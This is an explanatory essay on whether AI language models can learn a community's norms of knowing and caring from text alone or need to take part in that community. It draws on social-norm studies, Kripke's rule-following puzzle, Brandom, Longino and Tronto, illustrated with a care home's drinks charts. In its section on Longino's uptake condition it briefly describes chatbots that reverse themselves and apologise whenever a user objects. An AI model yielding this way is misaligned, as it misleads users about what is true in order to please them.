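# Whether AI systems can learn a community's norms of knowledge and care from data alone

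## What the question asks

Every community has norms, which are shared standards of acceptable conduct that members uphold by reacting to breaches. Some norms govern knowledge, such as what a person may claim and on what grounds. Others govern care, such as who should notice that somebody needs help and what counts as having helped. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, get most of their information about these norms from text that people have written. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), linguistics and philosophy disagree about whether a system can learn the norms from such text alone or must also take part in a community that corrects it and holds it to account.

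Suppose a new care home worker has read the handbook, every resident's care plan and ten years of daily notes, and remembers all of it, but has never worked a shift. What does she still lack?

Some of what a newcomer has to learn is local detail that nobody wrote down. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar first day, on which the newcomer has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. She learns from sanctions, which are any responses that penalise a breach, from silence or a frown to exclusion. To do so, she needs what Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of the paper, calls normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Some of what she learns may be impossible to write down. *A theory of appropriateness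 with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of how close to stand to somebody in conversation. If asked for the rule, some people would answer with a gesture and others would name different distances.

Even if the notes were much better and contained all of this, she would still never have done the work, and nobody would have had reason to ask her why she did it that way.

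### Describing, acting, answering

"Acquiring a norm" can mean three things. A person can describe a norm if she can say what it is and predict what others will approve of. She acts on it if she follows it, even when doing so is inconvenient. She is answerable under it if others can ask her for reasons, blame her or make her repair harm, and she can respond.

England's induction standards for new care workers use different verbs for what a worker must know and what she must be able to do. *Care Certificate standards updated 2025* (NHS England, Skills for Care and Skills for Health, 2025) explains that a worker can meet a requirement to "describe" or "explain" something with a workbook or written answers. If the verb is "demonstrate" or "show", an assessor must watch her do it during real work, unless the standard specifically allows a simulation. The well-read newcomer could pass most of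 the written part on her first morning, but almost none of the tasks an assessor has to observe.

Language models are already good at describing everyday social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations (laughing at a job interview, reading in church) and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the combinations were. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, then estimated the average rating for each combination. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it had to guess the average while each person gave a rating of their own. The researchers also distinguish extracting a collective signal from having human-like social understanding. The model made some odd mistakes,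 such as scoring waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3 out of 9, when people gave it nearly 8.

The norms it succeeded with were also American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with surveys from many societies. For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the models' predicted differences were almost unrelated to the differences in the surveys. With English prompts, the slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10, where 1 would mean that the predicted differences increased one for one with the surveyed ones. Prompting in Arabic did not help.

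Answerability is harder to test. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) starts with a speaker who says "There is a tiger." She has committed herself to believing it and to having a good justification. Her listener may challenge either commitment, or even the norm she is relying on ("Says who?"). Schlangen calls behaviour that merely fits a norm "norm conformance". "Norm participation" means treating the norm as a reason that one can offer, ask for and dispute. An image-captioning program that labels tigers correctly conforms to the norm but does not participate in it. Someone who disputes a label cannot hold the program to account, so Schlangen concludes that the organisation deploying it must take on its commitments.

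Chatbots have since narrowed part of this gap, because they readily give reasons and accept corrections when a user objects. But giving fluent reasons does not show that anyone can blame such a system or make it repair what it broke.

### Norms of knowing and norms of care

A norm of knowing is a shared standard for claiming, doubting, crediting and correcting. In the care home, such norms require the worker to write "drank his tea" only if she has grounds for it, to tell the nurse when she is not sure a resident took his tablet, and to correct the entry and warn whoever relied on it when she finds she has charted the wrong person. Professions add their own norms. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes law students who expect to learn law but mostly learn how to argue, which includes staying consistent with earlier judgments or justifying the departure, and citing authoritative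 sources.

A norm of care is a shared standard for looking after others. In a care home, a worker should notice that a resident's cup is still full at eleven, take responsibility for it rather than leave it for the next shift, and come back to check that what she did helped. These steps are close to the phases into which the political theorist Joan Tronto divides care. The check involves more than reading a number off a chart, since a resident who reached his fluid target because somebody kept pressing a cup on him may not have experienced that as help. *Preventing urinary tract infection in older people living in care homes*, a research review, notes that fluid targets can conflict with the duty not to force residents to drink.

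### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous number of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Pretraining is the purest form of learning from data alone, because nobody reacts to the model's bad guesses and the people who wrote the text never learn of them.

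Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they have the model write several answers to the same request, ask people which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Some developers also have a model judge draft answers against a written list of principles, and some reward results that a program can check.

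Training a model on people's ratings of its own answers is a borderline case between data and participation. *Review Essay* (2025), on the ethics of AI, reports the philosopher Peter Railton's recommendation that AI systems learn morals as people have traditionally thought babies do, by attending to others' responses and adapting to them. It adds that model training arguably already works this way. That claim is partly right, because raters respond to what the model does and the model changes as a result.

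Rating resembles participation less than it first appears to. A rater picks A over B, often without giving a reason, and is not affected by the answer. The model cannot contest the choice, and the rater may have no connection to the community where the model will eventually work. The ratings are also stored, so a developer can use them to train a different model that wrote none of the answers. For that model, they are only data. Hadfield describes feedback training as eliciting preferences from people's heads and embedding them in a system. She objects to storing judgments this way because a community's judgments keep changing after the collection ends, and gives the example of mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic. Rating is closest to participation when people respond to the conduct of the model being trained and continue to do so.

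### What "accurate" can mean

A record can be true about the world, what people do, or the standards people hold each other to. For example, a drinks chart could be true about how much a resident drank, how often staff offered him a drink, or whether a colleague says anything when someone skips him.

A written standard, what staff do, and what they hold each other to can all differ. *Investigating the impact of an online hydration intervention in care homes* followed three homes with a standard of seven structured drinks rounds a day. Staff recorded only 26% of some 19,100 possible rounds as delivered (for about 12% they recorded nothing either way), and the researchers found no clear match between the number of rounds delivered and the amount residents drank. A system would learn a figure of seven rounds a day from the written standard or a little under two from the log, but it couldn't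 learn much from either about who was thirsty. It also couldn't learn from any of these numbers what the staff hold each other to. If they miss a written standard three times in four and nobody remarks on it, the standard may not be a norm in that home.

Records of fluid intake can also be unreliable. In *A qualitative study exploring staff attitudes to maintaining hydration in neurosurgery patients*, hospital staff described estimating how much a patient had drunk from what was missing in the water jug, without knowing whether it was the first or second jug of the day. Other records are accurate but too coarse to learn from. *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* took place in a home for older adults that had previously recorded only whether residents drank, not how much.

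A model trained on careful factual labels can still learn the wrong norm. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a dress code and a rule about dogs in an apartment building. One group of people answered factual questions about each item (is this dog large?), and the researchers counted a breach whenever someone ticked a forbidden feature. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Logically the two groups should agree, but the share of people finding a breach differed on average by about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments and by 20 for meals and pets, with the second group more lenient. Telling the factual group what setting the items were for did not remove the gap. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels found more breaches than human judges did. People seem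 to apply a word like "large" differently when their answer decides whether a rule was broken.

What people do also differs from what they endorse, and post-training appears to move a model from the first towards the second. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on predicting 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The result reversed in one-shot games, where post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as base models, and in choices between lotteries, where they did so about twice as often. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model to expect approved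 behaviour, which makes its predictions worse once players have a history and start to retaliate or return favours.

The finding about prediction looks solid, since it held across 23 model families and many wordings of the prompt. But "normative" here refers both to what human raters approve of and to the solutions of game theory, which the post-trained models came closer to in one-shot games. Game theory's solution to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, which most raters would probably not approve of.

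### Two claims about participation

People who say that a system must take part in a community may be making either of two claims. The first is causal, that a learner needs to participate in a community to learn its norms. Experiments can test this claim. If a system trained on a fixed record kept to a community's norms, including unwritten and recent ones, that would count against it. Revaluing Care's *Care Norms and Carebots* makes this kind of causal argument. It holds that more responsive care robots would require something like the continuous bodily experience through which people learn, not just more data and processing power.

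The constitutive claim is that part of having a norm is being a participant. Similarly, studying every promise ever made does not amount to making one. If having a norm is like this, no training record could replace participation, however well the system behaved. The claim is strongest for answerability and weak for description, since anthropologists describe the norms of communities they do not belong to.

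The causal and constitutive claims are easy to confuse. Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, so conformance and participation would look the same. He replies that the objection assumes a single set of correct norms that the training data could contain. This reply is about what data can contain, so it supports the causal claim. The constitutive claim rests on his other argument, that a speaker, unlike a captioning program, takes on commitments.

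Hadfield wants AI systems to keep track of a community's norms as they change, but she says that being aligned with institutions is not the same as participating in them. She also points out that people learn a great deal by watching others, not only from having their own conduct sanctioned. A system that watched a community continuously but never acted in it would have more than a fixed record to learn from, but it would not be participating. If such a system learned the community's norms, that would count against the causal claim.

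Four positions recur in the debate:

- Data suffice: a large enough record of what people say, do and object to carries their norms, and a capable learner can extract them. An opinion piece in The Conversation already expected in 2018 that AI could "absorb all of the world's cultural norms and values", and Strimling and colleagues give the idea its best support so far, for describing norms.
- Data give a system general norms but not local or changing ones. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, building on Hadfield's theory of norms as patterns of behaviour that sanctions sustain, argue that norms vary too much and shift too fast for pretrained knowledge to track.
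- Participation is part of having the norm, because having it includes giving reasons under it, accepting correction and disputing it, as Schlangen holds.
- Neither data nor participation suffices unless the system has something at stake, so that being wrong or neglectful costs it something it cares about. An essay in Communications of the ACM comes close to this view when it says of machines, after describing how people care about honesty and truth, that they "do not and cannot care".

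## Arguments about norms of knowing

Philosophers debated whether examples can determine a norm long before anyone trained a language model. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks how a rule can show someone what to do next if anything she does will fit the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and most of the later debate concerns his version.

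### Rules and finite examples

Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Everybody has some limit like this, since there are infinitely many numbers. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that she has misapplied her own rule. He suggests that she has always meant "quus" by "plus", where quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

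| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Ana's past answers fit both rules equally well. More practice would not help, because if she adds numbers up to 1,000, the sceptic can move the cut-off to 1,001. Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild, but the sceptic only asks what fact about Ana makes it false.

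Ana could say that she learned to add by counting. She puts 68 marbles in one heap and 57 in another, combines them and counts all the marbles. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives different results from counting when the heaps are large. She could say instead that she is disposed to give the sum. But *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that people's dispositions are limited, because some numbers are too long for any brain to handle, and that some dispositions are mistaken. A person who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions settled which rule she was following, 28 would be correct by her rule, and nobody could make a systematic mistake.

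The argument then runs as follows:

1. What a person has done so far fits any number of rules that differ over cases she has not met.
2. No other fact about her, taken on her own, settles which of them she is following.
3. Unless something settles it, none of her next answers can be correct or incorrect.
4. Some answers are correct and others are not.
5. So something beyond her must settle it, and the best candidate is a practice in which other people accept some answers and correct others.

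In the last step, Kripke imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, when Crusoe feels sure that "green" applies to something, nobody's reaction can count against him, so whatever seems right to him is right. Once he lives among others, they can disagree with him, and they can say that he means green by "green" only if he mostly uses the word as they do. Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. He endorsed neither the puzzle nor this solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out.

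Simon Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than Crusoe. Its dispositions are finite too, so all its members might be following a rule that matches addition only up to the largest numbers any of them will ever add. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, so is whatever seems right to everybody at once. Wittgenstein needs the two cases to differ, and Wright (1984) stresses that, on Wittgenstein's view, the community and the would-be private speaker are not in the same predicament in the end. Blackburn seems right that adding people does not defeat the sceptic, since it only lengthens the list of examples. But a community does make it possible for one member to be wrong by a standard she does not control.

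Other critics doubt that a practice has to be shared. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and separately Colin McGinn, read Wittgenstein as requiring many occasions of use, which one person could supply. Blackburn thinks Crusoe could check himself against the signs he used in the past. John McDowell thinks the puzzle starts from a mistake Wittgenstein was trying to expose, the idea that a person must interpret a rule before she can follow it. If every interpretation needed another to support it, nobody could start following a rule, but people who have learned a rule mostly follow it without interpreting it first.

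The dispute over Crusoe matters less when the rule belongs to a community. Blackburn can defend him because somebody who belongs to no community has no obligation to respond as others do, but a care worker does. Ten years of daily notes may fit the rule "write that a resident drank only if you saw him drink". They also fit a rule that is the same until the home opens a new wing and then lets staff write down whatever they poured. The second rule is wrong because nurses, colleagues and inspectors would not accept it, and no list of past entries can guarantee that they would reject it.

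Even if a norm depends on a community's practice, it doesn't follow that a worker must have been corrected by that community to get the norm right. *Philosophical Investigations* uses the example of a signpost to separate how someone came to follow a norm from what following it consists in. Training may explain why a traveller goes the way the signpost points, but his doing so counts as following it only because there is a custom of using signposts. That custom needs a community, but somebody who had only read about signposts could presumably follow one on his first walk. So the argument supports the view that norms depend on a living practice, but it does not show that everyone who follows a norm must take part in that practice.

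### Whether machines are worse off than people

People also learn from finitely many examples. Wittgenstein describes a teacher who gets a pupil to continue a pattern, and who agrees, objects, encourages him or holds him back. Wittgenstein insists that the teacher has no fuller explanation to give. If asked how he himself knew what came next, the teacher would soon run out of reasons and continue the pattern without them.

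Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, nevertheless distinguish a speaker, who remains in a practice that corrects him, from a model under test, which faces only a benchmark. They describe the benchmark as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. They also ran experiments in which the rule stayed the same while the cases got longer. In one, they gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step, then the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct sums came with a correct set of steps.

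Barman and colleagues connect failures like these to quus, but the failures are poor evidence for the philosophical argument. The sceptic does not predict that anybody will fail at long sums, since his puzzle starts with somebody who answers 125. The puzzle would remain even if a model added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. The models tested are also well behind today's best, and plenty of people would slip somewhere in a 35-digit sum. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that a run of right answers is weak evidence about how a system reached them, because most of Qwen's correct five-digit answers did not come from correctly carrying out the rule it had in front of it.

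*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule. On this view, following a rule involves being part of a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify one's performance. That would exclude a model that nobody used, but users routinely evaluate and correct deployed chatbots. They also evaluate pocket calculators and discard faulty ones. If a calculator is not following a rule, then being open to correction is not enough, and whether something follows a rule must also depend on how it responds to correction.

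It would not help to look for the rule inside the machine. People tend to talk as though a machine's movements were already in it, Wittgenstein remarks, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. A model's internal numbers determine how probable each of its possible answers is, mistakes included. They do not mark which answers are the mistakes. (There is also a mathematical argument that a model trained on error-free text will still make some errors, but it concerns how often a model goes wrong, while the rule-following argument concerns what makes an answer wrong.)

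People and current models do seem to differ in two ways. People have similar bodies and upbringings, so they tend to extend the same examples to new cases in the same way. Kripke treats this agreement as a brute fact. A model may extend the examples differently without anyone noticing until the relevant case comes up. People also stay open to correction all their lives, while developers usually stop updating a model's parameters when training ends. Both differences make it riskier to rely on a model in new cases, which lends some support to the causal claim. Neither difference has to be permanent, since developers could keep correcting a model, and it might turn out to extend examples as people do anyway.

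### Assertion as commitment

Robert Brandom gives a fuller account of what responding to correction involves, mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a game in which all the players keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. Like Schlangen's speaker with her tiger, someone who makes a claim has to give grounds for it if another player challenges her. She also has to accept what follows from it, and she allows her listeners to repeat it and refer any challenge back to her. If she can neither defend the claim nor withdraw it, they stop relying on what she says.

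When a care worker writes "drank his tea, 200 ml", she entitles the nurse to count the 200 ml towards the day's total. If the nurse later finds the cup still full, the worker has to justify the entry or strike it out, and the nurse has to redo the total.

Applied to a chatbot, the argument goes like this:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it.
2. Only a speaker whom others can identify over time, and who can respond to their challenges, can have such a commitment.
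3. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh cannot respond to challenges about what it said yesterday.
4. So it produces sentences that look like assertions, but it does not assert anything.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) uses Brandom's account to explain why this matters to readers. When a claim is stronger than its grounds, readers build on it as a premise, and nobody holds the writer to account for what follows. In Bakhshi's comparison of 225 argumentative texts, those by language models contained about twice as much performed hesitation, meaning phrases that sound uncertain without identifying what is uncertain. The prompts asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain some of the hesitation.

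The trouble with the argument is that many people also write things they never have to defend. Anonymous reviewers and writers of unsigned leaflets do this, and most readers would still say they were asserting something. A defender of Brandom could answer that an anonymous reviewer is at least liable to a challenge, since an editor who found out who he was could ask him why he wrote what he did. A forgetful chatbot could produce a plausible reason today, but it would have no access to whatever led to yesterday's answer. This difference is real but only one of degree, since people also forget their reasons and make up new ones.

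Memory could narrow it further. Suppose the home uses a chatbot to write up its drinks charts, and the chatbot keeps a permanent log of each entry, the evidence for it, and who has read it. A nurse challenges yesterday's entry of 200 ml. The chatbot retrieves the carer's voice note behind the entry and finds that it was about a different resident. It withdraws the entry, alerts the two people who relied on it, and from then on asks for a full name before charting anything. The chatbot would then be doing most of what Brandom's scorekeepers demand of each other.

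Such a system might have learned the whole routine from text, but it could not have acquired the commitment to defend that particular entry that way, because the entry did not exist when the developers collected the text. The well-read newcomer to the care home also has no entries to answer for until she makes some. Brandom's account therefore supports the constitutive claim about being answerable, though in a modest way. It leaves open whether a system needs to take part in a community to learn how to behave once others hold it to its claims.

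Even if a chatbot has memory, it is unclear who the speaker is. Copies of one model may be talking to thousands of people at once, with no access to each other's conversations, and the developer may replace the model next month. Institutions have found ways to handle a similar problem. A newspaper corrects articles by reporters who left years ago, because the commitment belongs to the newspaper. A developer or a care home could take responsibility for a chatbot's claims in the same way, as Schlangen recommends for the organisation behind an image-captioning program.

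Memory does not give the system anything to lose either. In Brandom's game, players who fail to defend their claims lose standing, and users can likewise stop trusting a chatbot. But a person who would hate to be thought careless has a reason to check before she writes, while a chatbot may check only because its training made checking likely. If the chatbot checks as reliably as the person, the nurse who reads the chart is no worse off, although she may still want somebody to blame when an error gets through.

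Accounts of testimony that start from the speaker's mind would exclude machines more readily than Brandom's would. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most such accounts require a speaker to intend to communicate, and presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions. Bell proposes treating these systems as if they were human testifiers when working out, for example, when to defer to them. Brandom's account requires fewer guesses about what goes on inside a system, because observers can check whether the system defends, withdraws and repairs its claims.

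### Objectivity and criticism

Brandom's scorekeepers judge one speaker at a time. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, is interested in what makes a whole body of claims objective, and she thinks the answer lies in how a community handles criticism. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evidence alone often does not settle which theory scientists should accept, so their values and background assumptions influence the choice.
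2. People seldom notice an assumption that everybody around them shares.
3. People with different assumptions can notice it and object.
4. So claims are objective to the extent that they have stood up to criticism from varied people, in a community that takes such criticism seriously.

Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, explain the kinds of choice Longino has in mind. A theory may be simple but fit the data less well, or cover a wide range of cases with less accuracy. Somebody has to decide which quality matters more, and Longino holds that this decision must take account of the social and political setting of the research. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she lists four conditions a community must meet for its criticism to be effective.

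A community needs public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences or, in a care home, the handover meeting. A user who corrects a chatbot usually does so in private, so the next user never sees the objection and may get the same wrong answer. Researchers and journalists criticise models in public, but mostly for their general performance, so the criticism is rarely attached to a particular claim. Text from models has also entered the venues people built to criticise one another's work. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at several major AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

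**Uptake.** The community must respond to criticism, and its beliefs must change over time because of it. Taking criticism seriously also means standing by a claim when the objection is bad, so a chatbot that reverses itself and apologises whenever a user objects does not meet this norm, though it may look responsive. Changes that disappear when the conversation ends also count for little. Lasting changes usually go through the developer, who decides which complaints to act on and when to retrain the model. The critic often cannot find out whether her objection had any effect.

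**Shared standards.** Critics need to appeal to public standards that the people they criticise also recognise. Training on text does more to meet this condition than the others. Scientists have written a great deal about what counts as a fair sample or a sound inference, and a model can state these standards and use them to find faults in a manuscript. But Longino wants the standards themselves to be open to criticism. Even if a fixed record contains every past dispute about statistical significance, for example, it will not contain later ones.

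**Tempered equality of authority** means that whether a community listens to an objection should depend on the objection's merits and the critic's competence, not the critic's power. The equality is "tempered" because critics differ in expertise. A language model fits this condition badly. Nobody is obliged to answer its objections, so in that respect it has less authority than a student. But it may advise thousands of researchers who each take its answer for a separate opinion, which gives its assumptions more influence than any professor's. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect experiments in which writing with AI made people's texts or ideas more alike. In one, a system's suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. If potential critics come to write and reason like everyone else, the community has less criticism to take up.

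On the whole, the model does poorly on Longino's conditions, but it may be the wrong thing to examine, because the conditions apply to communities and no single scientist meets them either. A scientist who works alone can produce an objective result if other people scrutinise it, and they can scrutinise a model's output in the same way. So her argument doesn't show that a model has to join the community, provided that enough people with different assumptions examine what it produces.

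If nearly everybody who wrote a model's training text shared an assumption, the model is likely to reproduce it, and more text from the same people will not expose it. This counts against treating a model's agreement with its training text as a sign of objectivity. Having several models criticise each other would help to the extent that they differ, but models that learned from much the same text may have the same blind spots.

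### Words and what they refer to

The arguments so far assume that a model's sentences mean something. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), at least for a model trained only on text. They define "form" as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" as the relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

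1. Meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate.
2. Text on its own contains only the forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well, and can even respond to a message about a new coconut catapult by calling it a good idea. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks,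 the octopus doesn't know what to tell her, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

The octopus story no longer predicts behaviour well. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a similar plea for help, its replies were no use, but today's chatbots would give sensible advice. This does not refute the argument, for three reasons. The chatbots' training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Many current models also learn from images, and nearly all learn from people's ratings, so they no longer learn from form alone. And the argument's conclusion was about meaning, which on Bender and Koller's definition requires a connection to communicative intent and not just useful replies. Still, the octopus's failure was supposed to show that this connection was missing, and it is now much harder to produce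 a similar failure in current models.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen address a narrower question in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, including how her community uses it. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could, and he used the word as they did. A language model has never seen an elm, but its word "elm" comes from text by people who were writing about elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to elms too.

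The argument's weak point is the assumption that getting words from a community's text amounts to using them as a member of that community. A parrot that picks up "elm" from a forester also got the word from someone who was talking about trees, but few people would say that the parrot refers to trees. The case for a model is much stronger, because it connects "elm" with leaves, timber and disease as people do. But Putnam also intended to use the word as others did, and it is hard to say what would count as such an intention in a model. The argument therefore seems to support, at most, the conclusion that a model's words "may refer".

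If the argument succeeds, it establishes that a model's sentences can be about the world and can be true or false. This would not directly contradict Bender and Koller, since a word might refer to bears even if the system producing it doesn't intend to communicate anything. But it would seriously weaken the view that meaning requires participation, because it would show that a model can get some of what it needs from a community through text, without anybody responding to it.

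Much less follows for norms of knowing. Suppose a chatbot writes "Mr Hughes drank his tea", and its words refer to Mr Hughes and his tea. The sentence is then false if the tea is still in the cup. But reference doesn't settle whether the chatbot had grounds for writing it, marked its uncertainty, or will correct it later. The sentence can mislead the nurse about Mr Hughes only because she takes it to be about him.

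Tyler Burge's best-known example shows the same gap in people. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His word refers to arthritis because he belongs to a community that uses it that way, even though he misuses it. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so his claim is false. When the doctor explains this, he accepts the correction and stops making the claim. Externalism explains why the patient's remark was a mistake, and why the same remark from a model would be. Brandom is concerned with how the patient responds to the correction, and a model's words could refer to arthritis without the model responding in that way.

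A community's norms may also come to depend on AI systems. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that if the content of words depends on how a community uses them, a technology that keeps adding text to that community's practices can alter what the words mean. They distinguish a regularity, which is a recurrent pattern of use, from a norm. Suppose that staff in a care home start copying a chatbot's phrase "fluids encouraged" into notes where they used to write how much a resident drank. At first this is only a habit. It becomes a norm when somebody who still writes down the millilitres has to explain herself. By then the chatbot's text has changed a norm of knowing, although nobody treated the chatbot as a member of staff.

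## Arguments about care

The note "fluids encouraged" doesn't record how much the resident drank, whether he wanted a drink, or whether drinking did him any good. Some philosophers think the last two facts determine how well he was cared for, and others think they determine whether he was cared for at all.

### The phases of care

Joan Tronto's *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010) divides care into four phases that she worked out with Berenice Fisher. "Caring about" is recognising a need, "caring for" is taking responsibility for meeting it, "caregiving" is doing the work, and "care-receiving" is finding out how well the work met the need.

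Suppose Mr Hughes has left most of his afternoon tea for two weeks. Everybody on the shift walks past the full cups until a carer called Beth stops and wonders why (caring about). She tells the nurse that she will see to it (caring for). At three o'clock she brings a fresh cup and sits with him until he has drunk it (caregiving). When she comes back at five to ask how he is, he is cross with her (care-receiving). He had been leaving the tea because the toilet is at the far end of the corridor and he is afraid of not getting there in time. Although his drinks chart has improved, Beth has made his afternoon worse. He needs somebody to walk down the corridor with him at four, so the four phases of care start again.

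| Phase | What a system could do after training on records | What it would still need from Mr Hughes |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Notice that he is drinking less and list likely reasons | His own reason |
| Caring for | Give the task to somebody and chase it up | Nothing |
| Caregiving | Choose the drink, the cup and the time or, with a robot's body, bring the tea | Signs that he is swallowing safely, has had enough or wants to be left alone |
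| Care-receiving | Compare his intake before and after | Whether the tea helped |

Somebody can take responsibility for Mr Hughes even if he doesn't respond, but other people must be able to hold that person accountable if he goes thirsty. A system can pass tasks around without being accountable for any of them. The home could be accountable for the system, as it could for a chatbot's entries in the drinks chart.

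Older people often drink less because they worry about reaching the toilet. A model that has read about this might list it as the first explanation, but it would still be guessing about Mr Hughes. One of Tronto's warning signs of bad institutional care is that staff take needs as given, even though a professional may see a need differently from the person who has it, or have an agenda of her own. Another is that staff exclude the people receiving care from judging it, on the grounds that they lack expertise. A system trained on ten years of notes is prone to the first fault, because it can learn only what earlier staff thought residents needed. If staff never asked why a cup was full, their notes will record that residents refused drinks, but not that any of them were frightened of the corridor.

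The last phase does not depend on gratitude, or even on speech. Tronto (2016) points out in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* that a baby or a patient in a coma may never say that the help worked, but care is still incomplete until the need is met, and the carer has to look again to find out whether it has been. For Mr Hughes, this takes fresh evidence of how he is after this cup of tea, which no fixed record can contain. But a carer need not have learned to care from such evidence, since a system could learn from text that it should go back and ask, and then do so.

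Tronto also makes a causal claim, that the phases of care train people to be attentive, responsible, competent and responsive, because people get better at what they do often. Workers in women's shelters, for example, are more likely to spot victims of abuse elsewhere. The claim is plausible about people, though the example doesn't measure the effect. A model learns to recognize needs from what other people noticed and wrote down. This might work as well for common needs, but worse for needs that staff tend to miss.

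### Whether the receiver completes the care

Nel Noddings goes further than Tronto and puts the receiver's response into the definition. As Bennett (2023) sets out her view in *Degrees of Care*, W and X are in a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, described from the carer's side, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

The second condition holds if Mr Hughes can tell that Beth is trying to look after him, even though he is cross about the tea and it did him no good. Tronto would call the episode incomplete, because Mr Hughes still needed help with the corridor. So "care needs a response" can mean that somebody must check whether the help worked, or that the person must feel looked after, and either can happen without the other.

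Eva Kittay defends a view close to Noddings's by comparing caring with curing. A doctor has cured a patient only if the patient gets well, and in Kittay's full sense a carer has cared only if the other person takes up what she does as care. Bennett replies that doctors can cure a coma patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing, so the comparison does not show that care requires recognition. Recognition is also hard to verify. Noddings describes people who respond warmly to a carer even though they do not feel cared for, a response she calls a kind of ethical heroism.

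Bennett concludes that care comes in degrees, and that a missing response makes it worse, but it is still care. This seems right, and Noddings comes close to this view when she writes elsewhere that caring which fails to reach the other person is "only partly actualized". Still, she has good reasons for giving the response so much importance. The carer learns from it how well she is doing, and it keeps her going, since parents and teachers wear out when they get no response. An AI system doesn't wear out, so only the first reason applies to it.

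Even if Noddings is right, her definition does not set machines apart by how they learned, since a nurse with thirty years' experience also has to wait and see how a new patient responds to her help. The other condition, that the carer really does care, would exclude a machine. A user who feels that a chatbot cares about her is not recognising care if the chatbot doesn't care.

### From what people do to what one ought to do

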